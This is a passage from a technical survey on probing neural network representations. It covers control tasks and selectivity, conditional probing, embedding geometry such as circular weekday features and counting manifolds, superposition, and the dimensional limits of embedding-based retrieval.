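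In language data, many test examples repeat words from the training data. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map the embedding of "walk" to "verb". Because the word occurs in both the training and the test sentences, the probe can label it correctly at test time without using anything about its role in the sentence. Conneau and colleagues ruled this out in their tense test, but part-of-speech experiments usually split the data by sentence, so the same words appear in both sets.

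### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can gain by memorizing each word's tag. Their control task, which Voita and Titov later adopted, gives each distinct word one fixed tag, drawn at random with the same frequencies as the real tags. If 97% of the words in the test text also occur in the training text, a probe can score at least 97% on this task by memorization alone. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

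The probes were trained on representations from the first contextual layer of ELMo, for about 40,000 sentences of news text. The table gives accuracies in percent. The last three probes have the same form as the first three, but all the information they use must pass through 10 numbers.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
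| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The large neural probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 on the random one, so its small advantage on real tags may come from its greater ability to memorize. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for part of speech, as did the right amount of weight decay. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize a probe, mostly didn't help, and with two hidden layers it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

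Hewitt and Liang also tested probes that predict which word each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, every occurrence of a given word attached to the same randomly chosen target, which was the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on real grammar and 93.0% on the control. The simpler bilinear probe scored only 89.0% on real grammar, so restricting the probe lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Hewitt and Liang accept that a less selective probe may be the right choice for such a task.

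Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. The linear probe's accuracy was 96.6% on the second contextual layer, 97.2% on the first, and 96.3% on an untrained network running on ELMo's word embeddings. Judged by accuracy, the second layer seems to have gained almost nothing from training, but its selectivity was the highest of the three, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe has to rely more on part of speech itself.

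### The argument over memorization

Pimentel and colleagues objected that the control task is not much like language, because it gives even an ambiguous word like "love" the same tag every time. The ideal solution to the task is a lookup table with no trained weights, which returns the word's tag from the training data, or the most common tag if the word isn't there. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorizing. Pimentel and colleagues question why that is desirable, since learning a language involves memorizing many words.

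The two sides also interpret the same errors differently. The neural probe often labelled singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" in a way the network does not. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the neural probe made fewer errors overall, so a researcher who relies on the linear probe will be misled more often.

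Zhu and Rudzicz tried to reconcile the two approaches. They wrote a probe's loss as H(A) − I(A;Z) plus its gap, did the same for the control labels A′, and subtracted:

control loss − real loss = I(A;Z) − I(A′;Z) + H(A′) − H(A) + control gap − real gap

They assume the random labels are independent of the vectors, so I(A′;Z) is zero. The entropies do not depend on the probe. This leaves the mutual information plus a difference between two gaps. The error in Pimentel and colleagues' gain, which compares against altered vectors instead of altered labels, has the same form.

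The independence assumption does not hold for Hewitt and Liang's control task. If it did, no probe could do better than guessing the most common tag, yet theirs reached 92.8% accuracy. Once the random tags are fixed, a vector that identifies the word also determines its tag, so I(A′;Z) equals H(A′) and the control loss consists entirely of the gap. The difference in loss then measures how much harder it is to learn an arbitrary dictionary than the real task. This difference reflects ease of learning, which Voita and Titov measure more directly with codelengths, and is weak evidence of the amount of information.

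*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports the same problem in practice. Its probe, which prompts the language model instead of attaching a classifier, scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points less than on real tags. Judged by selectivity, it would have been the worst of the probes compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that using random labels does not guarantee that the control score comes from the probe alone.

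Zhu and Rudzicz ranked over 10,000 probe settings by selectivity and by gain. The rank correlations between the two criteria were weak (0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish), although Zhu and Rudzicz report that the criteria "highly agree". Correlations between the accuracy and loss versions of the same criterion were about as low (0.06 to 0.18), so perhaps all of these rankings are noisy.

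Researchers disagree about probe size partly because they want to measure different things. A bound on mutual information calls for the lowest possible loss, but finding out how simply the vectors encode an attribute requires restricting the probe or including its complexity in the measurement. In a separate 2020 paper, Pimentel and colleagues proposed reporting results for probes of several complexities. Barez and colleagues now present selectivity as a standard check and treat a high value as a sign that the representation encodes the attribute. This slightly overstates what selectivity shows. If training had given all nouns similar vectors that stayed the same in every sentence, a small linear probe would be highly selective even though the vectors contained nothing about how a word is used in a particular sentence.

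### A limit from the probe's capacity

A probe cannot memorize more than its weights can hold. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, turn this into a bound on training accuracy. Let the N labels be independent fair coin flips, unrelated to the vectors, and let the probe's weights hold at most P bits. Then

expected accuracy ≤ ½ + √((ln 2 / 2) × P/N)

The labels contain N bits, and the predictions depend on them only through the weights, so the predictions carry at most P bits about the labels. On average, at least 1 − P/N bits of uncertainty remain per label. A prediction that is right with probability a leaves at most h(a) bits of uncertainty about its label, where h(a) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. So h(a) is at least 1 − P/N. By Pinsker's inequality, h(a) ≤ 1 − (2/ln 2)(a − ½)², and rearranging gives the bound.

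A linear probe on 768 entries has 769 weights, including its offset. At 16 bits each, they hold 12,304 bits. For a million random labels, this limits training accuracy to 56.5%, so an accuracy of 90% would rule out pure memorization. For 20,000 labels the limit is 96%, which rules out very little. Cover's formula gives a tighter value for P, the number of bits the predictions can carry. On 20,000 vectors, this probe can produce at most about 2^4,700 different labellings, so P is at most about 4,700 bits and the accuracy limit falls to 79%.

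The bound assumes that each label is chosen at random, independently of the others. In a control task, a probe has to store only one tag per distinct word, however often the word occurs, so a million words of text may require far less memory than a million independent labels.

Zhang and colleagues used the bound to defend probes that test whether a language model has solved a puzzle before it writes anything. Their probe also adjusts the model's input embeddings, and for Qwen2.5-7B it has well over 20,000 trainable weights. Most of their puzzle sets have 20,000 training examples, so the bound rules nothing out unless each weight holds less than about half a bit. Their comparison with a randomly initialized model is more convincing. On most tasks, probes on the random model scored within a few points of guessing. The exception was a set of logic puzzles with four possible answers, where guessing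 scores 25%. On these, they scored 35% on the hardest version and 57% on the easiest, compared with 89% and 100% for probes on the pretrained model.

Another approach is to withhold the correct answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on arithmetic problems by reinforcement learning and decided each reward by coin toss. These rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the model cannot learn the task from them. In a version of OLMo-2 from the end of its main pretraining, random rewards raised accuracy by 4.3 points on average, while correct rewards raised it by 79.5. In a slightly later version, after the training data had shifted towards curated text, random rewards raised accuracy by 26.8 points, mostly because four of the eight runs improved greatly. The effect was unstable, and at some later checkpoints random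 rewards lowered average accuracy. This method measures what further training can draw out of a model, not what a frozen vector encodes.

### Correlated attributes and conditional probing

Even if a probe has not memorized its training data, it may be detecting an attribute correlated with the target. For example, a probe that uses only the word's identity will often appear to detect grammar. The usual remedy is to run a second probe on a baseline B, such as a word embedding that ignores context, and subtract its score from the first probe's. This difference can be misleading when the vector and the baseline each contain information that the other lacks.

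Suppose words are nouns or verbs equally often. For 90% of them the word determines the tag, and for the other 10% it gives no information about the tag. The baseline contains the tag for the unambiguous words and zero otherwise, while the vector Z contains the tag for the ambiguous words and zero otherwise. The baseline provides 0.9 bits about the tag and Z provides 0.1, so subtracting the baseline's information from Z's gives −0.8 bits, even though Z provides exactly the 0.1 bits that the baseline lacks.

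*Conditional probing* (2021), by Hewitt and three colleagues, instead gives the baseline to both probes. One probe receives B joined end to end with Z, and the other receives B joined to a vector of zeros. When performance is measured by log loss, the difference between them estimates the conditional V-information:

I_V(Z→A|B) = H_V(A|B) − H_V(A|B,Z)

In the example, this is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 bits. With unlimited probes, the method would be unnecessary for contextual vectors, because Z already determines the word. But a limited probe may fail to recover the word from Z and so score lower for a reason unrelated to context. This is how BERT's estimated gains on part of speech came out negative in six languages. A probe that receives both the baseline vector and BERT's can ignore BERT's, so apart from overfitting it should do no worse than the baseline.

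Hewitt and colleagues applied the method with linear probes to English text, using each network's own context-free input layer as B. Plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits about part of speech for ELMo's first contextual layer and 0.16 for its second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The second layer therefore adds nearly as much as the first, and most of its apparent deficit was in information that the input layer already had. Part-of-speech information also seemed to fade in the later of RoBERTa's twelve contextual layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part available from the input layer faded, while the part that depends on context stayed accessible much deeper. Conditioning reduced the differences between layers for dependency labels and changed nothing for names and sentiment.

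The result still depends on the family of probes. Suppose A is whether two coin flips agree, B is one flip, and Z is the other. A linear probe that receives both flips learns nothing about A, so the conditional V-information is zero.

The baseline also has to account for the right confound, which may not be word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by reading position alone. One control therefore gave every state at a given position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes for the main layers had positive selectivity relative to the shuffled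 labels, so they must have read something besides position. Their selectivity averaged 0.28 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Reconstructing the vector

Conditional probing deals with one baseline at a time, and its results for different attributes are hard to compare. In wav2vec2, a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The higher accuracy for the speaker doesn't show that the speaker matters more in the representation, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes.

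The encoding probe of *Beyond Decodability* puts all attributes on one scale by predicting the vector from the attributes. The researchers described each moment of recorded speech with five sets of features:

- acoustic measurements such as pitch
- probabilities of the possible speech sounds
- the speaker's identity
- syntax, including part of speech and position in the sentence
- a fastText vector for the word

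The researchers used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, to reconstruct the model's vector from all the feature sets. The score is the *unexplained variance*, the squared error on test data divided by the total variance, or 1 − R². They then removed one set of features, refitted the regression and measured how much the unexplained variance rose. If two sets overlap completely, removing only one of them doesn't change the score, so they also removed sets in pairs.

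In the basic wav2vec2 model and a version tuned to transcribe speech, removing the speaker's identity raised the error less than removing the acoustic or speech-sound features, even though the speaker was easy to decode. In the top four layers of a version tuned to recognize speakers, the full set of features explained most of the variance, but without the speaker's identity they explained almost none. An ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds from those layers with above-baseline accuracy.

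To study words and grammar, the researchers compared BERT with the basic and transcription versions of wav2vec2. In all three models, removing the word vectors raised the error more than removing the syntax features did. Removing the syntax features still raised the error when the word vectors were present, and the researchers conclude that the models encode syntax beyond what the words alone explain. The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the syntax features include the word's position and the length of the sentence, and position alone could account for some of the increase. The fastText vectors also represent words imperfectly, so part-of-speech labels may supply information about a word that a linear regression can't get from its vector.

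Unexplained variance depends on scale too. Imagine a vector of 100 independent entries, each with a variance of 1, in which one entry records the speaker's sex and the rest depend on the sounds. A probe can read the speaker's sex perfectly, but removing sex from the features raises the unexplained variance by 0.01. If the network multiplied that entry by 10, the increase would be 0.50, although a probe could read it no better than before.

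## How the geometry of an embedding changes the measurement

Scale is only one aspect of an embedding's geometry that can change a measurement. People often group it with several others under the name "geometric complexity", although they affect measurements in different ways:

- the shape of the boundary between attribute values, which may be flat, bent or in several pieces
- intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates it takes to describe where the vectors lie
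- the number of directions or entries that carry the attribute
- overlap, when several attributes use the same directions
- differences in scale between attributes

(Dherin and colleagues also gave the name "geometric complexity" to a specific quantity in 2022. It measures how smooth a network's function is by averaging its squared gradient over the training inputs, and it is not what the phrase means here.)

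The table gives the usual effect of each change, assuming an injective encoder, no noise and no limit on the size of the probe's weights. The share of variance is the fraction of the vectors' total variance that comes from differences between the average vectors for each value of the attribute.

| Change | Mutual information | Linear V-information | Codelength | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
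| The boundary bends | Same | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Each value's vectors spread into more dimensions | Same | Usually falls | Rises | Falls |
| A rotation spreads the attribute over more entries | Same | Same | Same, unless the code favours probes with few weights | Same |
| Other attributes use the same directions | Same | Falls if the probe cannot cancel them | Rises | Falls |
| The attribute's scale shrinks | Same | Same | Rises | Falls |

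### Curved features

In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the vectors for the days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do those for the months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found these circles with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped similar directions and examined the part of each vector that a group rebuilt.

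A feature can have two coordinates without being two-dimensional. Engels and colleagues call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent, for example, while dog breeds, each with its own direction, would never be active together. A circle is not reducible, because at every rotation, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two possible values. To test for reducibility, they searched for the rotation with the least mutual information between the coordinates and combined the result with a test for parts that are never active together. On this combined measure, weekdays ranked 9th among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th.

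A circular embedding makes some attributes hard for a linear probe to read, but not others. Place the seven days at equal steps around a circle in a plane, and let each be equally likely. Saturday and Sunday are neighbours, so a straight line separates them from the other days, and a linear probe gets all 0.86 bits about whether it is the weekend. Now suppose the attribute is whether the day is a Monday, Wednesday or Friday. The position on the circle still determines the answer, which has an entropy of 0.99 bits, but no straight line separates those three days from the other four. The best linear probe gets 0.04 bits, nearly as little as in the exclusive-or example.

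A linear probe on the full vector, which has thousands of dimensions, can fit any labelling of seven points in general position, by Cover's function-counting theorem. An attribute with a curved boundary in the plane can therefore have a flat one in the full space.

Engels and colleagues also suggest that the weekday circle represents time continuously. In Mistral 7B, a very early Monday lies slightly towards Sunday and a very late one slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt this interpretation. Changing the hour moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing a vector halfway to the next day along the circle changed the model's predicted hour by about a minute at most, while an equal push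 in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by more than an hour.

Gupta and colleagues also found that small changes to a vector affected later layers least near the seven days and more in the gaps between them. They conclude that the model treats the circle as seven separate states. They caution that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of such states, and weekdays are a discrete concept, so other circles may differ. Even so, the smooth curve through the seven averages has an intrinsic dimension of 1 because researchers drew it as a curve, so that dimension is not evidence about the gaps.

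### A count on a twisting curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model must track how many characters the current line already has, a count that can take many values. Linear regression on the vectors after layer 1 predicts this count with an R² of 0.985. Even with such a close linear fit, the vectors could lie along a curve rather than a straight line.

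The representation of a single number can span several dimensions. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve, and six dimensions were needed to capture 95% of their variance. The curve's intrinsic dimension is 1, because the count alone determines the position on it. A regression can recover the count by finding a direction in which the curve advances steadily, whatever the curve does in the other five dimensions.

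Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. A straight line with 150 distinguishable positions would need either very long vectors or very small steps between counts, while a separate orthogonal direction for each count would use 150 dimensions. The extra dimensions also let some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up, at a small offset, with a similar curve for the line width, which would be impossible if the points lay on a single straight line. The heads use this alignment to detect that the end of the line of text is near.

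Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost orthogonal subspaces. A flat boundary can therefore separate words that fit from words that don't, even though both quantities were initially represented as curves. A plane that Gurnee and colleagues derived from average vectors predicted real line breaks with an AUROC of 91%.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the counting task on openly available models and found features that peak at particular positions in the line, with no simple linear trend. A feature that rises and then falls can have zero correlation with the count, so a search based on correlation could miss it.

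### When a curve comes close to itself

A curve that bends a lot in a few dimensions has to pass near itself somewhere. With noise, this lowers the mutual information, but a measure that only compares neighbouring values will not detect the loss.

Neuroscientists use *Fisher information* to measure how well a noisy code distinguishes a value θ from values very close to it. Let f(θ) be the average response, and let every entry have independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Then

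J(θ) = ‖df/dθ‖²

which is the squared speed at which the response moves as θ changes. Integrating √J(θ) over θ gives the length of the curve.

In *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) simulated two neurons responding to 30 evenly spaced stimuli. They arranged the average responses along a straight line, then a bent one, then a folded one, without changing the length of the curve or the spacing of the points. The Fisher information was the same for all three, but the mutual information fell as the curve folded, because noise could now move a response from one side of the fold to the other.

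Folding a curve so that its two halves coincide shows how large the loss can be in an extreme case. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere on a straight curve 30 noise standard deviations long, the response carries about 2.9 bits about θ. After folding, it carries about 2.0 bits, because the response no longer shows which half θ is on. The Fisher information is unchanged everywhere except at the crease, so a probe that only had to tell 41 characters from 42 would score the same on both codes.

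The counting curve has a mild version of this problem. Gurnee and colleagues trained a separate probe for each count and found that a probe's response falls as the true count moves away from the one it was trained to detect, then rises slightly again further out. They call this *ringing* and show that it appears whenever many points are packed into a few dimensions while neighbours are kept similar.

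Uneven spacing can be better than even spacing when the attribute is a category, because distinctions within a category are irrelevant. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) proves that when noise is low, maximizing the mutual information between vectors and categories stretches the space near category boundaries and compresses it elsewhere. The Fisher information of the vectors then follows the rate at which the category probabilities change. Trained networks showed this pattern in the paper's experiments on Gaussian data and handwritten digits. Unexpectedly, the most stretched region is usually near the boundary but not exactly on it. This spacing makes the category easy to read from the vectors, but it makes anything that varies within a category hard to read.

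### How much room a cloud needs

A single attribute value usually corresponds to a cloud of vectors, because the vectors also vary with everything else about the input. *Manifold capacity* measures how many of these clouds a linear probe can separate. Each cloud gets a random yes-or-no label, and the clouds are separable if some hyperplane has all the "yes" clouds entirely on one side and all the "no" clouds entirely on the other. The capacity α is the number of clouds per embedding dimension at which the probability that they are separable falls to one half. When each cloud is a single point, α is 2 by Cover's theorem.

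Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky calculated the capacity for clouds of many shapes in 2018. The simplest are balls that each extend in D random directions. Let R be a ball's radius divided by the distance of its centre from the origin. When D is large and R is small, separating the balls is about as hard as separating their centres with a margin of κ = R√D, in units where the centres' scores have a standard deviation of 1. The capacity is then given by

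1/α ≈ (1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ)

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution.

In a 768-dimensional embedding, a linear probe can separate up to 1,536 points, but only about 400 balls of radius R = 0.1 and dimension D = 100, for which κ = R√D = 1. Doubling R or quadrupling D reduces the number of balls to about 150.

For very large balls, the capacity α = P/N depends only on each ball's dimension D, where P is the number of balls and N is the number of entries in the embedding. A hyperplane can avoid cutting such a ball only if it is parallel to all D of the ball's directions. This leaves N − PD dimensions in which to separate the P centres. By Cover's theorem, a hyperplane can separate up to two points per dimension, so P = 2(N − PD), which gives α = 1/(D + ½). For D = 10 and N = 768, the maximum is about 73 balls.

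Low intrinsic dimension can therefore help or hurt a linear probe. If the embeddings for each attribute value have low dimension, the values are easier to separate. But if the whole dataset lies in a low-dimensional subspace, the probe can fit fewer labellings. Methods that estimate mutual information from samples mostly benefit from a low overall dimension, because they need fewer samples.

### Which entries carry the attribute

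An ordinary probe shows that an attribute can be read from a vector, but not which entries encode it. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) searches for the smallest set of entries that predicts an attribute well. Trying every set is impossible, and even adding the best entry one at a time would be slow with neural probes, since choosing 50 of BERT's 768 entries would mean training about 38,400 probes for a single attribute.

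Their solution was a probe that needs training only once. For each attribute value v, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the vectors h with that value, with mean μ_v and covariance Σ_v. Bayes' rule then gives the prediction:

p(v|h) ∝ p(v) × N(h; μ_v, Σ_v)

To get the probe for a subset of entries, one deletes the other entries from μ_v and the matching rows and columns from Σ_v. This requires no retraining, because any subset of a Gaussian vector's entries is also jointly Gaussian.

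Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied this to grammatical attributes such as tense, number and case in 36 languages. On average, 35 of BERT's 768 entries were enough to capture a reasonable amount of the information, and adding more brought diminishing returns. Two entries largely separated past from present tense in English. FastText almost always concentrated the attributes in fewer entries than BERT did. Accuracy can mislead, however. In Latin, the probe averaged slightly over 65% accuracy, but always guessing the most common value did equally well, and the estimated mutual information was close to zero.

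The number of entries needed to recover an attribute depends on the coordinate system. Suppose one entry of a vector is the attribute and the rest are unrelated to it. A rotation can spread the attribute evenly over all 768 entries, and a search for informative entries would then find no small set that is enough. A linear probe would do exactly as well as before, because its weights can absorb the rotation. Kriegeskorte and Wei make the same point about brains, where very different sets of neurons can produce identical distances between responses. A count of 35 therefore reflects how a network uses its individual entries, while rotation does not change the number of directions a linear probe needs.

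A vector's length can also encode information. In *Probing with Noise*, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) separated length from direction by either giving each vector a random new length or replacing it with a random vector of the original length. They then trained a neural probe on the result and averaged the scores over 50 runs of each experiment. The table gives the AUROC in percent for averaged GloVe word vectors on four of the sentence tests by Conneau and colleagues.

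| Attribute | Original vectors | Random length | Random direction | Both random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 94.75 | 93.84 | 54.81 | 50.01 |
| Sequence of main phrases | 95.12 | 94.38 | 53.31 | 49.96 |
| Depth of grammatical tree | 77.99 | 76.89 | 51.37 | 50.10 |
| Tense | 86.32 | 85.94 | 50.13 | 49.98 |

Vector length alone gave a small but reliable amount of information about the number of words and the structure of the sentence, and none about tense. This makes sense for embeddings that average word vectors, because averaging more words cancels out more of their differences and tends to produce a shorter vector. In BERT, vector length instead carried information about whether something in the sentence was out of place, such as two swapped words.

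A linear probe can miss all the information in a vector's length. If short vectors are −1 or +1 and long ones are −2 or +2, with equal probabilities, both groups average zero, so the linear V-information about length is zero. Search systems that compare only the angles between vectors discard length.

### More features than dimensions

A d-dimensional space can hold only d mutually orthogonal directions, but many more that are nearly orthogonal. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions averages 0 and typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. A standard bound on random vectors shows that at least 28,000 directions fit in that space with every pairwise similarity between −0.1 and 0.1.

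According to the *superposition hypothesis*, networks exploit this room. As Engels and colleagues restate it, each vector is a sum

x = Σ f_i v_i

of many more features than there are dimensions. The directions v_i are nearly orthogonal, and most of the strengths f_i are zero for any one input. Engels and colleagues extend the hypothesis by allowing each feature to occupy a small subspace instead of a single direction, which makes room for circles.

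Superposition adds interference. The dot product of x with a feature's direction gives the feature's own strength plus a small contribution from every other active feature. If m other features are active with strength 1 and random signs, and the directions are random, the sum of these contributions has a standard deviation of about √(m/d). If d = 768 and the attribute is whether a feature has strength 1 or 0, a threshold at ½ gives the wrong answer 2.5% of the time with 50 other active features and 16% of the time with 200.

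A trained linear probe can do better than this if its weights cancel the features most likely to interfere, but it cannot cancel more independent features than it has spare dimensions. A decoder that uses all the feature directions, and the fact that few features are active at once, can often recover the whole combination exactly. Superposition therefore lowers linear V-information more than it lowers mutual information.

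Vectors for different days also overlap in the weekday plane. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of web text that each ended in a weekday. They used about a third to locate the plane of the circle and analysed the other 32,799. In that plane, the vectors for one day scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 of the radius apart. Much of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. After they subtracted the shift, the scatter fell to 0.23. A probe confined to the plane would misclassify many days, although the days keep almost the same arrangement in every context.

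### Scale and representational bias

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned two binary attributes of its input, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network classified both perfectly on new data, and its last layer computed both from the same vectors in the same way. Yet the easy attribute explained over 50% of the variance of those vectors, and the hard one only about 5%.

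This happens partly because networks learn easy attributes first. In the original experiments (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, 2024), training the network on the hard attribute first narrowed the gap, but the easy attribute still dominated. It also happens because a network can compute a nonlinear attribute in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another. The variance then spreads over more directions, and two networks that compute the same attribute may have dissimilar vectors.

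This affects any method that treats variance as a measure of importance. Principal component analysis finds the directions with the most variance, and the leading directions showed clear clusters for the easy attribute and little sign of the hard one. *Representational similarity analysis* compares two networks by computing the distances between each network's vectors for many pairs of inputs, then checking whether the two sets of distances agree. By this measure, a network trained on both attributes looked very similar to one trained only on the easy attribute and very different from one trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on several hard attributes looked less similar to one another than to networks trained on several easy ones.

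Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that the differences in variance correspond to real differences in how the network computes the attributes. They still call the differences biases because a researcher who relies on these methods will study only some of the attributes that the system uses. They found similar biases in transformers and image networks, and with different training methods.

Noise gives a better reason to use variance as a measure. If two binary attributes have separate directions and the first has ten times the variance of the second, the two values of the first are about 3.2 times as far apart. If equal noise in both directions makes a decoder wrong about the first attribute 0.1% of the time, the decoder will be wrong about the second 16% of the time. Kriegeskorte and Wei therefore recommend rescaling the space so that the noise is equal in all directions before measuring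 distances. In a brain, the distances then indicate how well any decoder can tell the stimuli apart. An artificial network normally has no such noise, so its distances have no comparable meaning unless one adds noise or rounding.

The scale of a signal can affect its codelength even when it has no effect on what the best linear probe can predict. A linear probe can use a larger weight to compensate for a smaller signal, but the larger weight adds to the codelength. With a standard normal prior, centring a weight on w adds w²/2 nats, on top of what its precision requires. A weight of 5 therefore adds 18 bits, but reading a signal with a tenth of the variance equally confidently takes a weight of 15.8, which adds 180 bits. Rescaling all the entries of the embedding to equal variance before probing reduces this effect, though it also enlarges entries that contain nothing useful.

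### One embedding for every query

An embedding usually has enough dimensions for a probe of a single attribute. Embedding-based search is more demanding because the same document vectors have to serve every query. The search engine stores one vector per document, turns each query into a vector, and returns the k documents whose vectors have the highest dot products with the query vector. Each query vector is in effect a linear probe for the attribute "relevant to this query".

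Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a limit on what d dimensions can do. Let all vectors have length 1, and require every relevant document to score at least 2γ higher than every irrelevant one. If each set of k out of n documents is the correct answer to some query, then

(n choose k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

The proof compares the queries for two different sets, S and T. Some document i is in S but not T, and some document j is in T but not S. The query for S scores i at least 2γ above j, and the query for T scores j at least 2γ above i. Since the vectors of i and j are at most 2 apart, the two query vectors must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, so comparing volumes gives the limit.

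With a margin of γ = 0.1, returning every possible pair from a million documents takes at least 12 dimensions, and returning every set of ten takes at least 52. Typical embeddings have far more, between 768 and 4,096. However, *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best margin for sets of k documents is about 1/(2√k) in any number of dimensions, so γ = 0.1 is impossible for sets of more than 25. The gap in scores cannot exceed the distance between the average relevant vector and the average irrelevant one, and the square of this distance, averaged over all sets of k, is at most about 1/k. Weller and colleagues list a minimum of 3,296 dimensions for sets of 1,000 from a million, but no number of dimensions would achieve a margin of 0.1 for sets that large.

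Bangachev and colleagues also prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient for a margin close to the best. If no margin is required, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents, so five can handle every pair. As with injective encoders, the dimension does not limit a reader with perfect precision. But with 50,000 documents, the known construction guarantees a margin of only about 7 × 10⁻²¹, which ordinary computer arithmetic would round away.

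Weller and colleagues also looked for the limit by experiment. They optimized the document and query vectors directly instead of computing them from text, and added documents until training could no longer make every pair of documents retrievable. Extrapolating from small dimensions, they estimate that this happens at 1.7 million documents for 768 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. These estimates depend partly on the training method, since Bangachev and colleagues succeeded in much smaller dimensions with a different loss function.

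To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. Its 50,000 documents are short lists of what people like, and its 1,000 queries are questions such as "Who likes Quokkas?" Each query has two correct answers, and nearly every pair from a group of 46 documents is the answer to some query. The best embedding models struggled to include even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100, while BM25, a traditional word-matching method, was almost perfect. When the collection contained only those 46 documents, the embedding models still found less than 60% of the correct ones in their top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all the documents and queries at once, answered every query correctly.

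Dimension does not explain these failures. Directly adjusting the vectors was enough to solve the 46-document version in 12 dimensions, and the models had at least 1,024. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) separated the limits of the geometry from those of the query encoder on 20 datasets, including LIMIT. They kept a model's document vectors and used the correct answers to search for the best possible vector for each query. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the correct documents. The models' own query vectors rarely retrieved more than 50%.

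The search used the correct answers, so it shows only that good query vectors exist. Finding them from the text of a new query is much harder. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, fine-tuned models retrieved over 95% of the correct documents for their training queries but only 15% to 25% for new ones. Wikum and colleagues also construct a task in which a small network could produce perfect query vectors, but a broad class of learning methods would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance.

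## Estimating mutual information in high dimensions

A probe's lower bound on mutual information starts from H(A), which is easy to estimate when the attribute has a few values. Other questions involve two high-dimensional variables, X and Y, such as how much information the embeddings of a photograph and its caption share, or how much a noisy embedding retains about the whole input. In a sample of 1,000-entry vectors, normally no vector occurs twice, so researchers can't count frequencies and have to estimate I(X;Y) from N matched pairs in some other way.

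The methods below all start from mutual information as an average log ratio, in nats:

I(X;Y) = E[ln p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))]

The ratio compares how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur if X and Y were independent.

### Counting neighbours

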